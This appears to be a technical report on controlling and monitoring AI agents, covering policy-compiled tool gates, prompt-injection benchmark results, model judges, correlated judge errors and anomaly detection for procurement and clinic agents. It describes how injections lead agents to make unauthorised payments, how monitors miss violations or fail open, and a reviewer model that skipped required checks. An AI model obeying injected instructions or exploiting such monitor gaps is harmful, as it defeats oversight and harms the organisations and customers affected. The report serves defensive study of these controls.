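| Airline, Gemma, no gate | 353 | 234 | 66.3% | 119 | 39.2% |
| Airline, Gemma, gate | 116 | 3 | 2.6% | 113 | 47.6% |
| Retail, Gemma, no gate | 611 | 188 | 30.8% | 423 | 52.4% |
| Retail, Gemma, gate | 582 | 40 | 6.9% | 542 | 50.2% |
| Airline, Llama, no gate | 413 | 359 | 86.9% | 54 | 22.8% |
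| Airline, Llama, gate | 28 | 2 | 7.1% | 26 | 46.8% |

With the gate on, the Gemma agent changed airline records a third as often, but the number of permitted changes fell only from 119 to 113. Almost all of the drop was in changes that were not permitted, so the violation rate did not fall simply because the agent did less. In retail, the agent made almost as many changes as before, and more of them were permitted.

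The Llama result is harder to interpret because its success rate doubled although it made only 28 changes in 250 runs. It succeeded in 117 runs, so at least 89 of those successes involved no changes, presumably because the customer had asked for something the policy forbids. An airline whose customers mostly make requests the policy allows would probably gain less.

Even for Gemma, the 8.4-point gain in airline success could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 18.0. The improvement was statistically clear only when the team required the agent to complete a task on two, three or four attempts. The small loss in retail could also be chance. A hand-written set of 16 airline rules had a success rate of 42.8%, no better than the 10 compiled rules.

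The violation rates depend on how one reads the policy's requirement that the customer explicitly confirm before any change. Yu and colleagues count each "yes" as permission for one attempt. If one "yes" may cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the airline rate without the gate drops from 66.3% to 36.8% and the retail rate from 30.8% to 13.6%. The gate still reduces violations under this reading, but by less. Under the stricter reading, the gate also blocked an agent that retried a booking after a formatting error, because the failed attempt had used up the customer's confirmation. The confirmation rule accounted for 61% of the gate's refusals in airline and 84% in retail, so a company would need to decide what one "yes" covers before compiling its policy into rules.

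Some clauses never became rules. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two requirements that the compiler had missed, one about where a refund may go and one about exchanging an item for itself. The gate produces no error for a missing rule, so an organisation has to check whether each clause in the policy has a rule that enforces it.

The gate took microseconds per decision. When the team replaced it with a language model that read the whole conversation before each change, the success rate was similar but the simulations took 74% longer. Compiling the airline policy took 40 model calls, which cost about a dollar with the commercial model. Yu and colleagues' company has kept the compiler's code private, so outsiders can inspect the published rules but can't regenerate them.

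### Results under prompt injection

The team also used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides prompt injections in material the agent reads. It has no written policies, so the researchers wrote a page for each of its four settings. The banking page became three rules: money may go only to a recipient whom the user has named or who appears in the account's history, a new password must come from the account holder, and the user must have asked for a change.

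| Setting | Attack success, no gate → gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate → gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office workspace | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the recipient's account number appears only in the bill. The rule blocks this payment because it can't distinguish the number from one that an attacker has planted in a document. The rule blocks few legitimate tasks in banking, where users usually name the recipient, but it severely limits the agent in Slack, where much of the work involves messaging people and opening links that appear only in content the agent reads. A procurement agent that pays invoices would have the same problem as in the bill task, unless the rule could take account numbers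 from a trusted supplier register.

The 8.3-point loss in banking is uncertain because there were only 16 ordinary tasks, and the team had already revised the banking policy after seeing how the agent did on them. The 0% also needs qualifying, because in 8 of the 288 banking attack runs the agent made a payment that the injection had prompted. The policy allowed these payments because they went to someone already in the account's history. With the Llama agent this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the payments totaled $41,250.

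### Tracking origins and proving code

The rules in FORGE, the monitor built by Palumbo and colleagues, use Datalog, a logic language in which a definition can refer to itself. One rule marks a supplier's document as untrusted, and a second marks anything that depends on something untrusted, so the label passes through any number of summaries and messages to the email the agent tries to send.

If every call is intercepted and the facts the rules rely on are accurate, FORGE guarantees that no call denied by its Datalog rules executes. Palumbo and colleagues state that there is no such guarantee for the translation of the English policy into Datalog, which a language model may have drafted. They check the translation for policy requirements that have no rule and for rules that match no requirement.

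Tracking origins can block a lot of legitimate work, because FORGE treats each message from a model as dependent on everything in the conversation so far. On AgentDojo, adding FORGE to an agent that received regular reminders of the user's request cut attack success from 14.1% to 0.9% but lowered the completion of ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%. Those results came from rules that examine the origin of individual arguments. Under a stricter policy, which refuses any consequential action once untrusted text has entered the conversation, the agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks.

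FORGE did better in customer service. The average airline success rate of three commercial models on τ²-bench rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, though one model did slightly worse. The retail rate hardly changed, going from 86.3% to 87.4%. The median decision took less than a millisecond. In a drug-safety system where agents needed a supervisor's approval to query a database, FORGE prevented all unauthorised queries; there had been 40 in 15 runs without it. All the answers were still correct, but the average run took 67 seconds instead of 59 because agents had to go back for approval.

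Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, apply formal proof to rules that a language model has written as Python code. The model also writes a contract for the code, which states what must be true before the code runs (C_pre) and what will be true afterwards (C_post). Logicians write the claim that a program p fulfils such a contract as:

`{C_pre} p {C_post}`

The system first asks the user about ambiguities in the request, then runs automatically generated tests, then passes the code to a verifier that tries to prove the claim. If the proof fails, the model revises the code and tries again. Tests of a £500 refund limit might cover £499 and £501, while a proof covers every amount the contract allows.

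The proof shows that the code matches the contract, but a language model wrote the contract, so a person still has to check that it expresses what the organisation wants. During live use, a language model also reads the agent's activity and fills in the code's inputs, such as the recipient and the amount. If it misreads the amount, even proven code will check the wrong number. VeriGuard, like ActGov, is therefore only partly a rule check.

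On a benchmark of attacks against an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriGuard reduced attack success from 51.9% to 0% and raised task success from 42.1% to 63.3%. A language model that judged each action also stopped every attack, but task success was 40.2%. The proof's contribution is unclear, because attack success seems to have reached zero before the researchers added that step. In a test of safety rules for web tasks, a version using GPT-4o caught 99% of forbidden actions with a precision of 91.3%, so about one block in eleven was a mistake.

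Miculicich and colleagues also compared refusals with and without an explanation, which Reddy and colleagues had not done. Agents completed 44.6% of their tasks when the software blocked a tool call and returned nothing, and 63.3% when it also named the policy the agent had violated and asked for a new plan.

### Changing the rules

An organisation may have to explain an old decision after the rule behind it has changed. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) describes a system that stores the policy version and the time with each decision. If a company lowers its refund limit in June, an auditor can still judge a March refund by the rules in force in March. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), staff never edit a policy that is in use. They prepare a new version, run it in log-only mode, apply it to a limited share of cases, and return to the old version if results get worse. That paper concerns a trained classifier,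 but the same precaution suits fixed rules.

An organisation can test rules earlier by replaying calls from old transcripts. Because the rules are deterministic, the replay shows exactly which calls a new version would have refused. Yu and colleagues used this method to find a serious mistake in rules for a telecoms company. The policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time when anyone should send one. The rule passed every structural check, but in the replay it refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%) from runs in which the agent had completed its task. The same condition also applied to the tool for restoring a phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls, so only one of its two uses needed repair.

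A rule with a high refusal rate may still be correct. In the airline replay, the confirmation rule refused 5 of 6 bookings from successful runs, mostly because the agent had reused an earlier "yes". Replay can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal or what would happen in situations missing from the transcripts.

*VeriWeave Govern* proposes summarising a replay as a list of the cases that a new version would newly allow, refuse or send to a person. A purchasing manager can review it without reading code. The list also shows how rules combine. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* warns that a new rule that looks reasonable alone can interact with existing ones and interrupt most useful work. For direct contradictions, *VEPA* (2026) uses a deterministic test of whether two rules with opposite verdicts can apply to the same event.

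The evidence on testing revisions is mixed. *Trace2Policy* (2026) reports that one redesign of a rule system, released without being tested on past cases, lost 9 to 11 percentage points. But when the researchers evaluated an automatic gate for revisions on 139 shipping records, it did not change the accuracy of the chosen actions and lowered the accuracy of the assigned categories by about 5 points, so they switched it off. This is a reason to have a person read the results of tests on past cases before deciding whether to release a revision.

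### Deterministic rules that give wrong answers

A deterministic rule gives the same answer every time, even when an outdated record makes that answer wrong. If nobody has removed a bankrupt supplier from the approved list, the check will approve every order to that supplier. Lists built automatically from past activity are also risky, because an outsider who appears in an account's transaction history becomes an approved recipient. Yu and colleagues suggest narrowing such rules by the payment's direction or age, or asking the user to confirm.

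A rule can also be wrong even when all the records are correct. Under the airline's policy, basic economy flights cannot be modified, but another clause lets these customers change cabin. The same tool handles both kinds of change, so the compiled rule blocked upgrades that the policy permits. The researchers found four such cases in their sample.

Their hand-written rules contained the same mistake and also refused all 228 of the airline calls that the compiled rules had refused, so comparing the two sets did not reveal the mistake. They found it only when they asked a separate language model to judge the refusals and checked its objections against the transcripts. They couldn't rely on that model alone, because in an earlier audit 30 of its 77 disagreements with the hand-written rules were factual errors.

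*Executable Governance for AI* (2025) reports that ambiguous or context-dependent wording may also produce incomplete or incorrect rules. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a check for errors in meaning. A language model translates each finished rule back into English and compares it with the original sentence, and a person reviews any rule that the system flags. This check would probably have caught the reversed telecoms rule, but it might well have missed the cabin mistake, because that rule matches its own sentence and conflicts only with a different one. A ticket agent who knew the fare rules would be more likely to notice the mistake in a list of refused calls.

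## What does monitoring the model itself add?

Model monitoring can show an airline problems that a rule check can't, such as that its agent has begun to misquote baggage terms or that twice as many customers as last month are asking to speak to a person. Staff score a sample of finished cases, and a second model can judge a tool call before it executes. The second model can assess conditions that code can't test, but it is slower than a rule and also makes mistakes.

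### Records and rates

Monitoring starts from the execution trace, the ordered record of the agent's tool calls with their inputs and results. The organisation should store the trace with the conversation and the versions of the model, prompt and rules in use at the time. Without those versions, nobody can tell whether a rise in errors followed a change to the prompt.

Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read that text for signs of trouble. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its newest model had become less dependable for monitoring. Tool calls are a safer basis for monitoring because they record what the agent did, regardless of what it wrote.

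Ordinary business records make it easy to measure how often staff correct the agent, how often it escalates a case to a person, and how often customers complain. Any of these rates can fall without the agent getting better. Corrections fall when staff stop reading the agent's work, and escalations fall when the agent attempts cases it should pass on. A customer who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to complain. A sudden change in one of these rates is worth investigating, but estimating how often the agent is wrong requires checking a random sample of its work.

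### A quality sample

Suppose an agent closes 10,000 requests in a month. A trained member of staff picks 200 at random and scores them against a written standard, and 12 fail. The estimated error rate is 6%, and the usual formula gives its 95% margin of error:

1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 200) = 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points

The true rate is probably between 2.7% and 9.3%, or 270 to 930 wrong outcomes a month. If 18 cases fail in the next month's sample, the estimate rises 3 points to 9%, but the margin on the difference between the two months is 5.2 points, so the rise could easily be chance. Halving a margin takes four times as many cases. It's often better to score a larger share of the cases where mistakes are expensive, such as refunds, and weight the results accordingly.

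The formula doesn't work when no case fails, because it gives a margin of zero. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a standard approximation instead: after *k* cases with no errors, the error rate is below about 3/*k* with 95% confidence. After 200 such cases, the rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 150 wrong outcomes a month. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, staff would have to score about 3,000 cases and find no errors.

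Lijo also proposes comparing the errors with the time saved. If an agent saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix (18 ÷ 0.03).

### Drift and changes of model

Drift is a change over time in the inputs an agent receives or in the decisions it makes. A clinic might find that its triage agent marked 8% of messages as urgent in September and 14% in December. Patients may have been sicker in winter, or the agent may have started to treat the same symptoms differently. The clinic can check by rerunning a fixed set of old messages through the agent. If the agent still marks the same ones as urgent, the incoming messages have probably changed. The set needs new cases from time to time because it only tests the kinds of messages it contains.

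The same fixed set of cases is useful when the supplier changes the model. The organisation should run each case several times, because a model's answers vary, and test the other controls with the new model too. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) applied one set of code guards to three agents on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. With the guards on, the share of tasks completed on all four attempts rose from 46% to 52% for GPT 5.4. It fell from 72% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the guards blocked too many legitimate changes. With only 50 tasks, the smaller differences may be noise. Still, a company that had approved the guards with GPT 5.4 and then switched to Sonnet 4.6 could have made its service worse without changing the rules.

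### A second model as judge

PolicyGuard is a language model that sits between the agent and its tools. Before any call that would change a record, it reads the policy, a checklist and the whole conversation. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then allows the call or blocks it with a message that names the missing step.

About two-thirds of the requirements in the airline policy concern procedure, such as whether the customer confirmed the booking after seeing a full summary. Much of the evidence that these requirements were met is in the conversation. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from a version of the judge, it approved no changes in 104 runs where a change was the right outcome.

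With the full judge, success on all four attempts rose by 12 points for GPT 5.4, 6 for Sonnet and 12 for Gemini. For GPT 5.4 and Gemini, the entire gain came from tasks where the agent should have refused the customer. On tasks that required a change, their success stayed at 19% and 23%. Several of the single-model results could be due to chance, but a test that pooled all three models supports an overall effect.

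A "decision gate" divides this work between code and a model. *Think Before You Act* (2026), published in October, presents one called JevAct. In advance, a language model turns the policy into Python code for facts in the records and yes/no questions for facts in the conversation. One of the questions for cancellations is whether the customer asked to cancel or only inquired about it. When the agent proposes a change, three steps follow:

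1. The code reads the call and the earlier tool results, and lists any violations that the records establish.
2. A "decision model" named Kev reads the conversation and the proposed call, and returns a probability of "yes" for each question. It writes no text.
3. A fixed rule combines the answers. An answer counts as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less.

If the code finds a violation or the answers don't satisfy the rule, the software discards the call and tells the agent what was wrong. The agent may revise its proposal twice, after which the next proposal goes through without a check. JevAct fails open by design, so an organisation that must stop a forbidden payment still needs a rule check after it.

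The researchers tested the parts separately on the 50 airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and one attempt per task:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50.0% |
| Every change flagged once, without checking it | 50.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and Kev's questions | 72.0% |

Code alone achieved most of the gain, and adding Kev's questions gained only two more tasks. The value of the judge's verdicts also depended on the agent. For another model, gpt-oss-120b, random flags at the same rate raised three-run success from 32% to 42%, as much as the full gate did, so a second attempt was apparently enough for that agent.

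JevAct looked stronger on telecoms tasks, where it also checks whether agents are giving up too early. The share of tasks completed on all three attempts rose for all eight agents, by an average of 16.9 points. The gain disappeared when a different model played the customer (a change of −1.8 points, with an interval from −7.9 to +4.4), so a company has little reason to expect the same gain with its own customers.

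### Setting the threshold

The same researchers replayed 260 airline calls they had already labelled as correct or incorrect. The number in each judge's name is its size in billions of parameters. The totals below combine results for short and long inputs.

| Judge | Counts as "no" at or below | Incorrect calls caught (of 101) | Correct calls flagged (of 159) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-27B | 5% | 32 | 2 |
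| Kev-9B | 5% | 10 | 1 |
| Kev-9B | 10% | 18 | 2 |
| Kev-0.8B | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Kev-0.8B | 15% | 9 | 2 |

At the 5% threshold, Kev-27B has a precision of 94% (32 of its 34 flags were correct) but a recall of only 32%. Changing the threshold can't recover all the misses, because 42 of the 101 incorrect calls violated nothing the questions cover. The questions cover the policy but not the details of what the customer wanted.

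A threshold that suits one judge may be useless for another. Kev-0.8B caught nothing at the 5% setting, so an organisation that switched to it at that setting to save money would have had a judge that approved everything. The small judges' results at the higher settings overstate their performance, because the researchers chose those settings using the correct labels.

If a judge's probabilities were accurate, the organisation could derive the threshold from its costs. Let *p* be the probability that a call breaks the policy, *L* the loss if it goes through, and *B* the cost of blocking a legitimate call. Blocking is cheaper when:

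*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which means *p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If a wrong refund costs £190 and a mistaken block costs £10 of staff time, the organisation should block any refund with more than a 5% chance of breaking the policy. JevAct blocks an action only when Kev gives at least a 95% probability that a requirement has failed. By the same calculation, that threshold makes sense only if a mistaken block costs 19 times as much as a missed violation.

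Such caution is probably due to the number of questions. If a gate asked 12 questions and each independently raised a false alarm on 2% of correct calls, it would flag about a fifth of correct calls. *Think Before You Act* also warns that the probabilities may be inaccurate. An organisation is safer choosing its threshold from a few hundred of its own labelled calls, with serious mistakes weighted more heavily, and it can send uncertain calls to a person.

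### The cost of a model judge

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compares three ways of applying a security policy to tool calls: logic rules, hand-written code and a language model. Given the same facts, each method decided all 20 test scenarios correctly. The researchers designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect scores show only that each method can express this policy.

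The model used an average of 2,748 input tokens and 586 output tokens per decision, while the rules and the code used none. When Ravindran and Deochake cut the explicit rules from the model's prompt, its input roughly halved but its accuracy fell to 75%. It wrongly blocked four scenarios and wrongly allowed one. When they removed the code's rules about combinations of actions, such as reading private data and then contacting an outside service, it missed four forbidden workflows and its accuracy fell to 80%. Both methods need a carefully specified policy, and the model adds a charge for each decision.

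Delay is easier for customers to notice. When Yu and colleagues replaced their compiled rules with a reimplementation of PolicyGuard, simulations took 37.1 seconds instead of 21.3, an increase of 74%, and the model version made 347 calls to a judge. In the original study, PolicyGuard added between 13.0 and 44.8 seconds per task. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a related system that also runs its judge before replies to the customer. Tasks with that system took 5.45 to 5.78 times as long as with an unguarded agent.

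Smaller judges can be much faster. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tests a compact model, PolicyGuard-4B, that added about 0.27 seconds over a ten-step task, while the agent took 2.86 seconds per step. But the share of web tasks completed within the policy rose only from 10.2% to 16.3%.

Monitoring costs little per task. In the JevAct tests with GPT-4.1 as the agent, using Kev-27B as the judge cost an estimated $0.0017 per airline task, compared with $0.0231 for GPT-4.1 as the judge. For 100,000 tasks, the totals would be $170 and $2,310. Waiting time is probably a greater problem than price in a live chat, but neither the wait nor the price matters much for purchase orders that an agent prepares overnight.

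### Shared errors

A model that checks another model may repeat its mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this reduces the value of a panel. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct and calculated how strongly the errors of each pair of models correlated. The average correlation was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

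9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 sentence pairs, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to share fewer than one such failure. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Its overall accuracy was 72.0%, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. By the same formula, two models with this correlation are equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes.

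Using a judge from a different company has limited benefit. The most strongly correlated pair in the study was Claude and Gemini, which come from competing developers. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found a clearer benefit, with a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel outperformed every individual judge. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5.

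In these studies, every model answered the same question. An agent, however, must work out what to do next, while its judge only has to decide whether one proposed step meets a list of requirements. That difference may explain why PolicyGuard improved results even though Kang and colleagues used the same model as agent and judge. They also report that the separate judge did better than asking the agent to check its own call. A second check by the same model can therefore help, but the objection still applies when the agent and judge both lack the fact that decides the case.

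A judge can also fail because it doesn't check the evidence. In an October 2026 experiment, Lijo had one Claude model review short financial briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. Software had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up the source of any figure, and its instructions set a penalty of 3 minutes for each lookup and 600 minutes for each missed error. Checking all nine figures added up to 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error (27 ÷ 600).

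When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, 30%, no wrong number got through in 40 briefs. When he stated a rate of 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong number. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped, as 26 of 40 reviews described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. Across all the versions, the reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it. An organisation can prevent this kind of failure with ordinary software that rejects a review unless the reviewer has made the required lookups.

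The experiment can't show whether models share blind spots, because software planted all the errors the reviewing model had to find. The drafting model made none of its own in 140 briefs. The study also covers only one reviewing model and one type of document.

An organisation can use the quality sample to measure the overlap for its own agent. In the example with 12 failures, staff would check how many the judge had flagged. If the judge had approved 10, it would be missing most of this agent's errors, however well it scored on a general test.

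## How are unusual workflows and supplier patterns detected?

Three orders of £4,800 can each pass a rule that requires approval above £5,000, and a model that checks them one at a time has no basis for flagging them. If the same person sent all three to one supplier in a week, they may have split a £14,400 purchase to avoid approval. Anomaly detection can find patterns like this by comparing each run or order with a baseline, which is a learned or written description of normal activity. Most departures from a baseline have an innocent cause, so a flag is only a reason to look more closely.

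### Wrong order and wrong content

An agent's workflow can be abnormal because its steps are out of order, as when a procurement agent submits a request before looking up the budget. The steps can also be in the usual order but include one that doesn't fit the case, as when a clinic's agent reads about a sore foot, asks for a recommended department and then sends the patient to ear, nose and throat.

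Both kinds of anomaly can occur without an attacker. *TrajAD* (2026), a study of faulty agent runs, lists invented tool parameters, endless loops and redundant steps among the common anomalies. Normal work also varies. *Detecting Undesired Process Behavior by Means of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) examines a real log of purchase orders. For one type of purchase, the three most frequent sequences were an order followed by a goods receipt, the same two steps after an internal request, and an order followed by two receipts. A detector that accepted only one of these sequences would regularly flag ordinary purchases.

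Checking the order of the steps is not enough when someone has altered their content. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) compared detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attacked run above a random normal one (0.5 is guessing). A detector that saw little more than the tool names and the length of the responses reached 0.640, while one that read the arguments and responses reached 0.917. The second detector still had trouble with small changes, finding 36.8% of attacked runs when only the arguments had been altered, compared with 86.9% when both arguments and responses had been.

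### How TraceAegis learns a workflow

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that looks for both kinds of anomaly. The detector uses gateway logs, which record the name, input, output and order of each tool call. It doesn't need the agent's prompt or reasoning, so a company could apply it to an agent it has bought and can't inspect.

The software first arranges the tools in levels. It starts from the earliest position at which each tool appeared in any past run, then adjusts the levels until they fit all the runs. In the clinic example, a tool that supplies symptom keywords is on level 1, a tool that recommends departments is on level 2, and the checklist tools of the 18 departments share level 3. The departments share a level because the agent may consult orthopaedics before or after psychiatry.

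Next, the software splits each past run into units that each contain one tool from each level. A run that consulted orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units: keywords → recommendation → orthopaedics and keywords → recommendation → psychiatry. Eighteen units cover any combination of departments, whereas a list of whole runs would need 306 entries just for patients who visit two departments.

A language model then records the conditions under which each unit occurred. It might record from one run that knee pain led to orthopaedics, and from another that arm pain did. It merges the two into a single rule that lists both symptoms.

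When a new run arrives, the software splits it into units in the same way and applies two checks. The structural check flags the run if any unit has not occurred before. If the run passes, a language model performs the semantic check by comparing the run's conditions with the learned rule. The model accepts similar terms, such as "chest discomfort" for "chest pain". The structural check is deterministic, but the semantic check's results depend on which model the organisation uses.

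### The clinic and procurement tests

Liu and colleagues built a clinic triage agent and a procurement agent and collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces from each. In half of the abnormal traces, improper requests or manipulated tool responses caused sequences that had not occurred before. The other half followed a familiar sequence but had content that didn't fit, such as a request submitted through the equipment division for a supplier audit, which is a service.

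The team compared TraceAegis with the same language models working alone. Each cell in the table gives precision, then recall, in per cent.

| Model | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Procurement, model alone | Procurement, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 59.2 / 76.0 | 72.2 / 93.3 | 98.1 / 34.7 | 76.7 / 71.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.5 / 77.7 | 92.7 / 97.0 | 95.5 / 49.0 | 94.0 / 93.3 |
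| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 78.8 / 58.3 | 85.7 / 94.0 | 89.3 / 39.0 | 98.9 / 86.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.5 / 81.8 | 91.8 / 96.7 | 96.6 / 75.3 | 88.3 / 93.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.0 / 77.7 | 96.7 / 96.3 | 95.0 / 75.7 | 93.0 / 93.3 |

The paper's introduction gives the overall scores for the two agents the other way round, but its detailed counts agree with the figures above.

TraceAegis raised recall for all five models on both agents, but precision fell in five of the ten comparisons. In procurement, the learned sequences made structural anomalies easy to find, and TraceAegis caught all 150 with every model. It caught between 64 and 130 of the 150 runs that had a familiar sequence but the wrong content, depending on the model. GPT-OSS caught 13 of these runs alone and 130 with TraceAegis.

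Splitting the runs into units was essential. When the team switched off that step on the clinic data, the accuracy of the GPT-OSS version fell from 94.7% to 42.0%, worse than a coin toss, because the model merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into one muddled rule. Removing the learned conditions lowered accuracy less, to 88.8%.

The team also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, where authorised testers attacked an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities. It detected 132 (94.3%) of the 140 runs in which the testers had altered the sequence or conditions. In one type of attack, the agent wrote its report before verifying its findings on running software. This agent normally works through five stages in a nearly fixed order, so departures are easier to recognise than in customer service, where conversations vary widely. Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm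 rate for the trial.

### Signals from suppliers and invoices

An agent can follow its usual workflow and still pay a fraudulent invoice. To find those payments, a company has to compare records across orders and suppliers. The table shows one way to compute each of five common signals. The periods and limits are examples, and a company should set its own based on past records.

| Signal | Calculation | Innocent explanation |
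|---|---|---|
| Changed bank details | The account on the invoice differs from the one on past payments, or someone edited it in the supplier record in the last 30 days | The supplier has changed banks |
| Split orders | Add up one requester's orders from one supplier over seven days; flag them if each is below the approval limit and the total is above it | Separate needs arose in the same week |
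| Duplicate invoice | Compare supplier, amount, date and invoice number with earlier invoices, allowing small differences | Equal monthly instalments |
| Large first payment | Divide the first payment by the median first payment to suppliers in the same category | A deposit on a large project |
| Sudden concentration | Subtract the supplier's share of the category's spending over the past year from its share this month | A competitor has run out of stock |

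A change of bank details deserves particular attention because the message announcing it may come from the supplier's real email account. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025), a study of fraudulent business email, describes attackers who take over legitimate accounts and use them to send invoices. The sender and wording may then look normal, with only the account number wrong. Staff can check the new details by calling the supplier on a phone number that was on file before the change.

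Duplicate detection must tolerate small differences, since a supplier may send the same invoice as "INV-1042" by email and "INV 1042" by post. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes one agent that looks for these near matches across several fields and another that compares invoices with purchase orders and contracts. The three-way match, a stricter version of this comparison, requires the amounts on the order, the goods receipt and the invoice to agree within a set tolerance.

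All the signals depend on identifying the supplier correctly. If the records list "E ON Next Energy" and "E ON Next Energy Ltd" as two companies, neither company's total will include all the orders. *The Payment Heterogeneity Index* (Christodoulides, 2026) used approximate matching on six months of payments by City of York Council and reduced 1,911 supplier names to 1,896. The same matching merged York City Football Club with the York City Football Club Foundation, which may well be separate organisations with separate bank accounts. Such a mistaken merger can make a normal payment look like a change of bank details.

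### What tests of payment signals have found

Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, tested payment signals on simulated agents that buy online services. They took prices and failure rates from real transactions. With the detectors set to send no more than 10% of normal sessions to a person, the software flagged 6.5% of new normal sessions, and caught the following shares of the problem sessions:

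| Problem | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Seller provokes repeated payments for one request | 100% |
| Payments that creep upwards | 89% |
| Payment split to stay under a limit | 53% |
| Money redirected to a different payee | 6% |
| Genuine seller charges 15% to 70% too much | 3% |

Each row covers only 26 to 36 sessions, so the figures could be off by nearly 20 percentage points. The results in the last two rows are no better than flagging sessions at random. Overcharging is hard to detect because prices often move for legitimate reasons, and 14.6% of honest purchases in the simulation cost at least 15% more than the seller had quoted. Duplicates were easy to detect because every request carried its own identifier, which distinguishes paying twice for one thing from buying two of it. The same signal also caught 410 of 411 sessions in which an agent had paid twice by accident. A company probably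 can't expect similar results with paper invoices that lack such an identifier.

Changed bank details are still worth checking, despite the poor result for redirected payments. A company that keeps a register of verified accounts can check whether the new account exactly matches one in the register.

Christodoulides looked at whole payment histories. The method groups each supplier's payments into clusters of similar amounts, then multiplies four measures: the number of clusters, the asymmetry of the amounts, the weight of extreme payments and the distance between the clusters. The highest-scoring supplier had one cluster around £3,100 and another around £154,600:

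2 × 1.22 × 4.43 × 27.85 ≈ 300

A supplier of residential care had four clusters but scored only 13.5, because they all lay between about £2,200 and £3,700. The low score is sensible, since several rates for the same service are common. The 12 highest-scoring suppliers received 23.5% of the spending on the 119 suppliers with enough payments to analyse.

No one knows how many of the 12 deserved an audit, because the council's records don't show which payments were improper. Christodoulides, who has worked as a fraud examiner, reviewed five suppliers and found their scores plausible, but only one of them was on the shortlist. The method also needs at least 50 payments per supplier, which excluded 1,777 of the 1,896, so it would miss a fake invoice from a new supplier with only a few payments.

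### False alarms when abnormal runs are rare

The precision figures for TraceAegis come from a test in which about half the runs were abnormal. A working procurement agent should produce far fewer abnormal runs, which would sharply lower precision even if the detector worked equally well.

With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis had a precision of 93.0% and a recall of 93.3% in procurement. On a test with equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs, those two figures determine the false-alarm rate, the share of normal runs that the detector flags:

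false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision = 0.933 × 0.070 / 0.930 = 0.07

Suppose the agent completes 10,000 runs in a month and 10 are abnormal. The detector catches 10 × 0.933, or about 9, of those. It also flags 7% of the 9,990 normal runs, or about 700. Staff would have to review roughly 76 alerts for each real problem they find. The next table repeats the calculation for other rates.

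| Abnormal runs per 10,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (as in the test) | 4,665 | 350 | 93% |
| 380 | 355 | 673 | 34% |
| 200 | 187 | 686 | 21% |
| 10 | 9 | 699 | 1.3% |

The figure of 380 comes from real purchasing data. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting risky transactions, includes 251,734 records from a multinational company's purchasing log and labels 3.8% of them as risky. Purchases that need a second look may therefore be much more common than attacks.

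This arithmetic can change which detector is best. The Gemini version of TraceAegis came third in procurement by the usual combined score of precision and recall, but it raised about 3 false alarms on 300 normal runs, compared with 21 for DeepSeek. At that 1% rate, it would raise about 100 false alerts over the same 10,000 runs and still catch 8 or 9 of the 10 abnormal ones. Three false alarms are too few to measure a rate precisely, so a company would first need to test the detector on several thousand of its own normal runs.

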